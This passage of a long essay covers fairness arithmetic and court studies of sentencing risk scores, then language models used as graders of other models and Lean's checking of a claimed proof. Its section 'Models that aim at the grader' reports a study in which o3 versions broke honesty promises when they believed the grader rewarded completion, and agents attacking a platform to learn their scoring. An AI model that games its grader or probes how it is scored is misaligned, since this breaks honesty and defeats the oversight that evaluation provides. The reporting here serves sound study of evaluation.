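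These two claims concern different fractions. ProPublica examined the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had labelled high-risk. Northpointe defended the tool's precision, the share of people labelled high-risk who did reoffend. The two fractions are related through the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that reoffends, and the detection rate, which is the share of reoffenders labelled high-risk.

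In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 defendants have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a detection rate of 0.6 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| People labelled high-risk who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
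| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

The high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But someone in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label as such a person in group B, which was the kind of difference ProPublica objected to. The general relation is:

- False positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision)/precision × base rate/(1 − base rate)

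If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with the same precision and detection rate in both must have different false positive rates, unless it produces no false positives or detects no reoffenders. To lower group A's false positive rate to 0.17 while still detecting 60% of its reoffenders, the tool's precision in that group would have to be 0.78. A person flagged by the tool would then have a 78% chance of reoffending in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

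A similar conflict affects calibration. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend. If one group reoffends at a higher rate than another, a calibrated tool will usually give that group more high scores, including to members who will not reoffend.

The arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no forecast, including one a judge makes without a tool. But judges do not usually record their forecasts, so nobody could have calculated their false positive rates as ProPublica did for COMPAS.

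The formula can't determine which kind of equality matters more. A judge who reads "high risk" needs it to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of getting the label by mistake. The second concern matters more in a criminal court than in a bank, because a borrower who is wrongly refused can try another lender.

The base rates are also open to dispute. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will arrest more of its residents for the same conduct, and a tool that predicts arrests will treat that difference as a difference in behaviour. Pennsylvania switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction for this reason. That probably reduced the problem without removing it, since a conviction usually starts with an arrest.

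### What Virginia's judges did with the score

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences. *Assessing Risk* describes fears that the longer terms would cause a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. The legislature wanted to make room for violent offenders by diverting the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders from prison. The state's sentencing commission built a points table from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and introduced it statewide in July 2002.

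A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the table and, if the score was low enough, ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For someone facing a year or less in jail, the alternative was probation or another penalty outside jail. For someone facing a longer prison term, it could also be a shorter stay in jail.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether the recommendation changed sentences by comparing defendants just below and just above the cut-off. The two groups are much alike, except that only those below the cut-off get the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to it. Judges evidently paid some attention to the recommendation, since defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

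The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median judge still diverted about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. It also reports that the overall diversion rate for eligible offenders fell from 34% to 33% after the state adopted the tool, although it could have risen by up to a quarter if judges had followed the recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing the change in results for eligible defendants with the change for defendants the tool did not cover. If sentences had become harsher for everyone in 2002, this comparison would not attribute that change to the tool. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

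The figures in the published appendix cover nearly 65,000 defendants and are precise enough to rule out large benefits. Relative to the comparison group, incarceration of eligible defendants rose by 1.0 percentage point and reconviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 0.5. Chance could easily explain both increases, but a fall of more than about 0.7 points in incarceration, or 0.3 in reconviction, would be hard to reconcile with the data. When Stevenson and Doleac counted the three years from release instead of sentencing, reconviction rose by 1.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. New felony charges over the same period did not clearly rise, so the results do not establish that the tool increased crime.

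A recommendation could shorten sentences at the cut-off without reducing them overall if judges shifted jail and prison time from low-risk to high-risk defendants, as the 2019 draft suggests they did. The tool's designers let it recommend only leniency, but a judge who saw an empty box learned that the defendant had not scored as low-risk.

This reshuffling did not reduce crime partly because the tool predicted badly. In a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, Virginia's score ranks the reoffender as riskier 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A more sophisticated formula would not have helped much, since Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model, which used much more information, including race, reached only 59.1%. One difficulty was that the tool covered only nonviolent offenders, who were fairly similar to one another.

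Judges also tended to depart from the score in favor of young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, but defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score and the same sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. Even so, after the tool was adopted, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In the appendix's simulations, the increase would have been between 8 and 16 points if judges had fully complied with the tool, depending on what diversion involved.

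The judges thus spared young people the harsher treatment they would have received under the tool. But they gave Black defendants sentences about an eighth longer than those they gave other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The 2019 draft found no evidence that the tool had changed racial disparities statewide. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded to it most, partly because judges there were more lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same scores.

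Although these results refer to judges, prosecutors made some of the decisions to ignore the risk score. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the prosecutor had already agreed to, and prosecutors could see the score during those negotiations.

Virginia used a separate instrument for sex offenders, which could only make the recommended sentence harsher. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. People just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below it, yet average sentences for rape fell after the state adopted the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the scores may have given judges political cover. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have. Judges can cite a low score if a lenient decision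 turns out badly. If this hypothesis is right, judges found the score more useful for defending a decision than for making one.

### Protest and a stripped-down tool in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its sentencing commission to develop a risk instrument in 2010, and the commission took ten years to introduce one. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. Civil liberties groups and local organisers argued that the tool would reproduce racial bias in policing and the courts. Probation officers objected because they were already overworked and would have to write the additional reports.

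The commission had no power to drop the project, so it removed the most controversial parts one at a time. An earlier version had shown the judge the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. Outside reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the high-risk category was inaccurate and that the scale for violent crime produced too many false positives. The commission dropped the violence scale and raised the cut-off for high risk, but kept the high-risk category and continued to use gender, against the reviewers' advice.

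In the final version, the judge sees only a small text box, which reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high and "NA" if it is typical. The judge therefore can't tell from the box whether a defendant is low-risk or high-risk. These changes limited the harm a bad score could do, but they removed most of the information a judge might have wanted.

Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials about the tool. The judges, who came from five counties, overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to take part, and she suspects that those who did knew more about risk assessment than most. If so, the result is more convincing, because judges who know less about such a tool are unlikely to use it more. The commission's own early analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

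Pruss attributes the failure mainly to organisation. Counties differed greatly in how often judges ordered presentence reports and in what the reports contained. A recommendation to order a report was redundant for judges who always ordered one, and in counties that rarely used reports, the probation office had no extra staff to prepare them. The commission's changes had left the tool with little to offer, and judges had not been properly informed about it. The tool may also have done unintended harm by creating hidden work for probation officers and keeping some defendants in jail longer before sentencing.

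### Why the judges set the scores aside

Pruss doubts that distrust of algorithms, the obvious explanation, accounts for the resistance in Pennsylvania, because even strong supporters of risk assessment there had no use for this particular tool. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people quickly lost confidence in an algorithm that made mistakes. Judges in Virginia appear to have relied on the score less as the years passed, which is consistent with this aversion to algorithms. But they would also have had good reason to rely on it less if they gradually noticed that it was little better than chance.

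The evidence for conflicting aims is stronger. Virginia's judges consistently departed from the score in favour of the young, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only been poor forecasters or suspicious of statistics. They seem to have known that young offenders were likely to reoffend but to have thought that their immaturity should count for more. A more accurate tool would not have changed their minds. This explanation fits Pennsylvania much less well, because ordering a report about a defendant doesn't conflict with any aim of sentencing.

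Some professionals resist algorithms because they feel threatened. Pruss cites studies of Los Angeles police officers and of judges and prosecutors who feared that new software would monitor their work and limit their discretion. Some stalled or fed the system useless data. Such fears probably mattered less in Virginia and Pennsylvania, where nobody had to follow the tool. Virginia did check whether judges followed its sentencing guidelines and required them to justify departures in writing. But the diversion recommendation only added a more lenient option to the range the guidelines already allowed, so a judge could ignore it and still comply. By contrast, at the American bank whose overrides led to a discrimination case, the successor reviewed every officer who departed from the score.

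Judges may also overrule a risk tool when its recommendation is the default. In Kentucky, defendants whom a pretrial tool rated low or moderate risk were supposed to go free without paying bail unless the judge decided otherwise. According to the American Constitution Society, the median judge overruled this default about two-thirds of the time, and the release rate for these defendants rose only from 63% to 67%. Judges also rejected recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap. Letting judges overrule a tool can protect defendants from its mistakes, as it did for young defendants in Virginia, but it also allows judges' own biases to affect the outcome.

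The courts also lacked the financial pressure that made lenders follow scores. A bank loses money when its officers ignore a good score, but when a judge imposes an unnecessary prison term, the prisoner and the state bear the consequences. Legislators wanted fewer people in prison, but they needed the cooperation of judges, who were held responsible for the people they released.

### Desert and the record of unaided judges

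Even a perfect forecast would raise a problem in sentencing that it does not raise in lending. If two men had stolen identical coats and a tool could predict with certainty that only one of them would steal again, a longer sentence for that man would punish him for a theft he had not committed. A common view is that a sentence should reflect what an offender deserves for what he did, which would make the prediction irrelevant to how much punishment is just.

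The Supreme Court of Wisconsin largely accepted this. It listed four purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending and identifies treatment needs, so the court considered it a "poor fit" for deciding how long a sentence should be. It quoted scholars who argue that risk should not justify giving offenders "more time than they morally deserve".

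A defendant must also be able to respond to the reasons for his sentence. Wisconsin law requires the judge to explain those reasons, and the defendant may dispute the facts behind them. Loomis, for example, denied that he had driven the car during the shooting. A defendant would find it much harder to answer the claim that people of his age and sex with a similar record often reoffend, because it may be true whatever he has done and whatever he intends. Publishing the formula would let him check the calculation, but his score would still be based on how a group behaves.

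This objection is weaker when a tool is used only to shorten sentences. If a thief deserves at most a year in jail, giving him probation because he is low-risk does not punish anyone more than they deserve. The Virginia results weaken this defence, since some defendants without the tick appear to have received longer sentences than they would have before the tool existed.

Defenders of risk scores reply that judges without them still make predictions, but with no formula that anyone can check. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin conceded that courts had often left decisions about treatment and supervision to a judge's intuition. In the best-known study on this side, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated using an algorithm to decide which defendants to hold before trial. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing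 the jail population, and also reduce racial disparities. They also cite research that found racial bias in judges' predictions.

This is a serious reply, and it is supported by the fact that Virginia's judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same scores. But Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail, where the judge's main task is to predict and the defendant has not yet been convicted. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is the problem of selective labels again. And their simulation assumed that the algorithm would make the decision, whereas Virginia gave its scores to judges and the benefits did not appear.

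Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that a judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may look mistaken to a researcher who measures only crime, but may have decided that jail would be wrong for someone so young. If so, studies that measure only crime overstate how many errors judges make. People may still criticize the leniency, but they would be arguing about how much youth should excuse, which a better forecast can't settle.

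The case for better prediction is therefore strongest in decisions that are supposed to depend on risk, such as bail or the terms of supervision. When a judge is deciding how much punishment someone deserves, evidence that judges are inconsistent is a good argument for clearer rules and closer review, but it does not show that the sentence should depend on a forecast of future crime.

### Court rules on AI in 2026

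The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published on 3 June, would forbid courts to use AI to score anyone's risk of fleeing, reoffending or failing to appear, or to assess whether someone should get bail. It would also forbid the use of AI to predict the future conduct of parties, accused persons or witnesses. No authority could relax these bans. The court took comments until 15 July, and the Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft on 24 November.

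The draft otherwise contains a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption. It would allow courts to use AI, with approval and supervision, for transcription, translation, legal research and scheduling. Jagran reports that Kerala's High Court has already made a tool called Adalat AI compulsory for recording witness statements across the state, and that Indian courts use another tool to translate judgments into more than 15 languages. These tools can make damaging mistakes, but a person can check a transcript against a recording.

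The draft would let an AI system advise on sentencing if a judge evaluated the advice independently. A judge could not escape responsibility for a plainly wrong decision by blaming the system's output or its opacity. Wisconsin lets a tool estimate risk but restricts its influence on the sentence, whereas India would allow advice about the sentence but no forecast of what the defendant will do. India's approach would prevent the disputes over base rates and false positives, but judges would have to make their predictions unaided.

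Other countries also keep the final decision with a person. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* reports that Canada's Judicial Council prohibits judges from delegating decisions to AI, and that Brazil supervises and audits its courts' AI systems through a central platform. The same article warns against human review that merely approves the AI's output, but the American experience suggests that judges may just as easily ignore it.

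India's ban might not cover the simplest instruments. The draft defines risk scoring as something an AI system does, and AI as a machine-based system that infers and learns from data. A points table like Pennsylvania's, which a clerk could add up by hand, might not count as AI.

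## Language models as graders of other models, 2022 to 2026

A court can ignore a risk score because the judge will decide the case anyway, but developers of language models need too many evaluations to do without machines. Until 2022 they relied mainly on paid raters, who compared two answers to the same request and picked the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict the raters' choices, and developers used its scores to train the language model. The reward model was therefore already grading most of the answers, but it had learned to do so from human judgments on a sample of them.

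In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that used a language model instead of human raters to judge harm. The model read pairs of answers to requests that might lead to harm and chose the answer that better fitted a principle from a short list written by Anthropic's researchers. The researchers then used these choices to train the reward model. Human raters still judged which answers were helpful.

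In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and had both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and this result became a common argument for using a model as a judge. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) note in *Judge's Verdict* that the same work exposed biases towards longer answers and answers in a particular position.

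*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes AI graders that serve as reward models during training, markers during testing or monitors once the model is in use. In training, a grader's verdict is in effect binding, because the score changes the model before anyone has read the answer. A test score is closer to advice, since the developer can still release a model that did badly.

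### How a judge turns a rubric into a score

The instructions to a judge model usually contain the task, a criterion, the material to assess and the reply format. For example, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gave Qwen2.5 models a news article, a summary of it and a description of a quality such as coherence, and asked for a single digit from 1 to 5.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Narayanan read off the probabilities of the five digits and used them to calculate an average. Suppose the judge gives a 5% probability to 2, 25% to 3, 60% to 4 and 10% to 5:

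- Score = 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.75

The average can separate two summaries that would both get a 4 if the judge simply wrote its likeliest digit.

To check such scores, researchers often calculate their correlation with people's. But a judge can have a perfect correlation with people while marking every answer one point lower than they do. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the mark itself and allows for agreement by chance:

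- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model judge and a person each pass 50 of 100 answers and agree on 84. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.34/0.50 = 0.68. If each passes 90 answers and they still agree on 84, they would agree on about 82 by chance, and kappa is only 0.02/0.18 = 0.11. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters judge answers differently, or just that nearly every answer deserves the same mark.

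### Where judges match people

The evidence for AI judges is strongest when they are given a reference answer. Han and colleagues at Nvidia had three experts mark each of 1,994 answers against a reference, giving no credit, half credit or full credit. Agreement between the experts averaged a kappa of 0.80. Of 54 models given the same task, 27 agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, and four of those were more consistent than a typical person.

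This task is narrow because the judge only has to decide whether two texts give the same answer. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested other judges on 200 technical questions from the same collection. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for people. On a broader set of requests, where raters chose between two answers, the best judge reached 0.75 and people reached 0.92.

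### Which people a judge agrees with

Narayanan used an existing collection of 1,600 summaries, in which sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five online crowdworkers had scored every summary for four qualities. The largest judge's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality, but with the crowdworkers' scores at only 0.03 to 0.07. Whether a developer kept this judge would probably have depended on which group's ratings they had.

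Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of the other four, so the crowd was not answering at random. But the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger raised its agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 without bringing it closer to the crowd. The experts' scores also differed between summarising systems, while the crowd's depended more on the article, which made the crowd's ratings of little use for choosing a system.

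The result shows that a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" means little unless one knows which humans. It does not prove the experts right. They rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers could not. Narayanan also tested only one collection of summaries, whose makers had already found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings.

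Some companies deliberately choose the people whose judgment a model learns to reproduce. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI interviews specialists, turns their reasoning into written standards, and adjusts a judge until it reproduces specialists' labels. Dawes favoured a similar division of labour, in which people choose what to look for and a machine applies it. In tests on AI answers about the news, the judges' F1 scores against the experts' consensus ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. Models without the standards did worse at assessing sources. Forum AI has an interest in this result, but a judge plausibly does better when told what experts care about.

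AI judges can also agree with one another more than with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models from different companies then rated how fully each analysis covered each legal step, comparing it with the court's own reasoning. Agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students on Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance much as kappa does. Each model's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33.

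The students' alpha of 0.09 understates how much they agreed. They gave mostly 4s and 5s and landed within a point of one another 87% of the time, much like the two raters who each passed 90 answers. The models spread their marks more widely, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. The students' low alpha also limits how well anyone could match them. Even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three such raters, by the usual formula for averaging noisy ratings.

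The models and the students also ranked three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order, and the models disagreed among themselves about how concise the analyses were. But the students found the analyses weakest on whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society, while for two of the three prompts the models gave their lowest marks to the preceding step, whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. Three models from rival companies can evidently agree on a judgment that trained people don't share, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

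### Steady verdicts that miss what matters

A model judge may match people's verdicts by responding to features that merely tend to accompany good answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for this with small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others took a claim further beyond its evidence, for instance by extending a result about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

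Seven language-model judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it more certain. A developer who tested only for consistency would have rated the judges highly, but a judge that ignored the text entirely would get a perfect score on the same test.

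Chen and colleagues also found that rules based only on surface features, such as length, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match about half. The voters may still have been judging content, because good answers may also tend to look different from bad ones. But a model judge could match some of their votes without understanding the answers.

Verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a strong judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the same two answers were swapped. Developers can ask for verdicts in both orders and compare them. Adding more judges is a less dependable remedy. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 89.6% of the time by majority vote if their errors were independent, but still only 80% if they always made the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took several verdicts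 from one model, the errors had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.97. Mixing different models did not make the errors independent either.

When the correct verdicts are known, counting the judge's mistakes is more informative. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers known to contain some points on a ten-point checklist and lack others. On 180 of these answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present, so it would pass too many answers. A standard reliability statistic did not reveal this problem, because it was 0.52 for both the judge's marks and error-free ones.

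### When the answer key is wrong

Counting a judge's errors requires someone who knows the right answer, and such people are becoming harder to find. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They considered using an AI judge to compare formulas but decided that it would add its own errors, so they asked for hard-to-guess numerical answers and checked these against the experts' solutions.

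OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Its final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in an audit of 230 expert-written physics questions, which traced 86 of 98 rejected questions to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model.

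The experts kept the authority to settle disagreements between Astra and the answer key, because a physicist can redo a calculation and see which answer was right. But Astra's answers had become a reason to doubt the experts' answers. This kind of rechecking starts from a disagreement, so it cannot find a mistake that the model and the answer key share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools while working out their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

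### Why mathematicians accepted Lean's verdict

Mathematicians have a machine judge whose authority does not depend on agreement with people. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking. Like an endgame tablebase, it relies on proof rather than estimates, so persuasive writing does not help a proof pass.

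On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. Mathematicians had good reason to be wary, since people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026).

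The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds, which answer questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier:

- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
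- The code compiles. Dozens of people had confirmed this on their own machines.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

A mismatch between a theorem and its statement in Lean is easy to overlook. Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The attempted statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said it did. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in the library before the proof arrived, so nobody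 could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

A proof checker can also have bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, passed both Lean and a second checker. Lean's developers responded by strengthening the kernel and adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that comes with a mathematical proof of its own consistency. A translation of this checker into a second programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the original. Both versions accepted Alpöge's proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

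Mathematicians thus accepted the proof before anyone had fully understood it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it. Checking Masullo's proof meant following all 940 pages, whereas trusting Alpöge's meant trusting a short statement and several checking programs that anyone with a large enough computer could run.

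Lean checks only whether a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether the statement expresses what they meant, and they will probably spend years working out the ideas in the proof. Developers can use a proof checker like this when a model's task is to prove a theorem, but not to decide whether an answer is helpful or a legal analysis is thorough, because nobody knows how to write those standards as formal statements.

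### Models that aim at the grader

For such questions, developers depend on judges that respond to text written by the model being assessed. In training, that model may therefore learn to win the judge's approval instead of doing what its developers wanted, much as KataGo's opponent learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgments. This is hard to detect, because a model that has learned to seek approval behaves like one that has learned to do the task properly whenever the judge rewards what the developers wanted.

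Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

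| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions tended to side with the grader against the company's leadership, and the late version did so far more. Højmark and colleagues used documents to convey the grader's preference because a model that reads about it in its instructions may suspect a test. The results may not carry over to released models, which do get safety training. The documents also described the grader only as an automated scoring process, which need not be a language model.

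The late version's 9% is as worrying as its 87%, because a developer who tested that copy would have found a model that nearly always kept its promises, and could not have told from the score that its honesty depended on its estimate of the grader's preferences. A model that acts to raise its score may also try to find out how the scoring works. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR concluded that AI agents had attacked a software platform mainly to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. Forum AI keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't tune their models to them, but secrecy gives less protection when the model itself tries to discover how it is scored.

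## Which features of the earlier handovers AI judges share

Developers gave AI judges power over the training of other models within a few years, although evidence of the judges' accuracy was good for some tasks and weak for others. Accuracy therefore can't be the only reason people hand judgment to machines. They may also do so because outsiders press experts to justify their decisions, because there are too many cases for people to judge, or because a machine's verdict protects those who follow it from blame.

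### Why judgment passes to machines

Proven accuracy best explains why authority passed to machines in chess and Go, where any professional could play the program and see that it was stronger. It doesn't explain what happened in clinics, where formulas usually did at least as well as professionals for decades, yet most professionals didn't change how they worked. Accuracy is also not the main reason pilots must obey the collision-avoidance system TCAS over a controller, which is that the crews of both aircraft have to follow the same source.

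Anicker expects machines to gain authority more slowly where skill is hard to measure, as in journalism, because people there can stress the machine's weaknesses or redefine what the work is for. AI judges are a difficult case for this view because developers soon let them assess helpfulness and harm, which are very hard to measure. But the people they replaced were paid raters, who could not redefine the job.

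The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that professions insist on impersonal rules under pressure from outsiders who distrust their judgment. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law let the Corps build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to Congress to attack the Corps's figures.

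A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, calculated benefits differently. When both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, their methods gave conflicting answers, and the political fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another fight, so the engineers gave up some of their discretion. American accountants lost a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders said that figures mislead without a professional's interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories that investors could trust. In *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss other experts who would have adjusted their methods and made exceptions if sceptical outsiders had not been watching.

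Porter writes about rules that people apply, but a rule strict enough to defend against hostile questions leaves little to judgment, so it is easy to automate. His explanation fits lending well, since discrimination law gave lenders a reason to prefer a scorecard they could defend. Chess is a poor fit because no outsider demanded that grandmasters justify their opinions.

Pressure also fails when a profession is strong enough to resist it. After insurance scandals in Victorian Britain, the government tried to impose standard accounting methods, but actuaries and accountants persuaded it to rely on their skill and judgment instead, according to *In Numbers We Trust* in Issues in Science and Technology. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in public matters. Judges fit that description, and in Pennsylvania the public protested against the risk tool but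 did not challenge the judges' discretion.

A profession's strength can't explain why it kept its discretion if the profession counts as strong because it kept it. Judges had a separate source of strength, because the law makes them responsible for the sentence. But pilots had legal command of their aircraft and still lost some control to Airbus's hard limits, which engineers built in before any airline bought the aircraft.

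Cost and volume explain why mortgage software spread during a rush of refinancing, and they explain the spread of AI judges even better. They don't explain why clinics ignored formulas that cost far less than a case conference. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, asks what would happen if machine evaluation became cheaper still. TypeSafe AI named its model Jev after William Stanley Jevons, the economist who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. A firm that checks 10% of its transactions might start checking all of them, or it might assess a proposal on twenty criteria instead of three.

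Hill offers this as a hypothesis and separates evaluation from authorisation, which is deciding that the grounds are good enough to act on. Low cost explains why a machine evaluates so many cases, but it doesn't justify accepting the verdicts. Evaluation and authorisation are easy to confuse in practice. If software acts on every score above 0.9, whoever chose that threshold authorised thousands of actions in advance, probably without looking at any of them.

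The least flattering explanation for these handovers is that they protected people from blame. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008) reports the criticism that quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". This fits the American bank where departures from the credit score led to a discrimination case, after which it was safer for officers to follow the score. It may also fit Virginia's judges, who gave shorter sentences for rape once they could cite a score. But the same judges often rejected recommendations to keep low-risk offenders out of jail, although following those would also have protected them from blame. The explanation does not fit Airbus's limits, which gave pilots no such protection.

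Lending had all of these pressures at once, which probably explains why scoring went further there than in any other institution. For AI judges, the main pressure is volume. Developers need millions of answers judged whether or not they have a reliable judge, so their use of one is poor evidence that it deserves its authority.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases on features that affect whether anyone could discover and correct a machine's mistakes. The last column describes AI judges that score other models during training.

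| Feature | Credit scores | Airbus flight limits | Chess engines | Sentencing risk scores | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Months or years, only from loans made | Seconds, but emergencies are rare | Hours, from results the engine doesn't decide | Years, mostly from people at liberty | Seconds to never, depending on the task |
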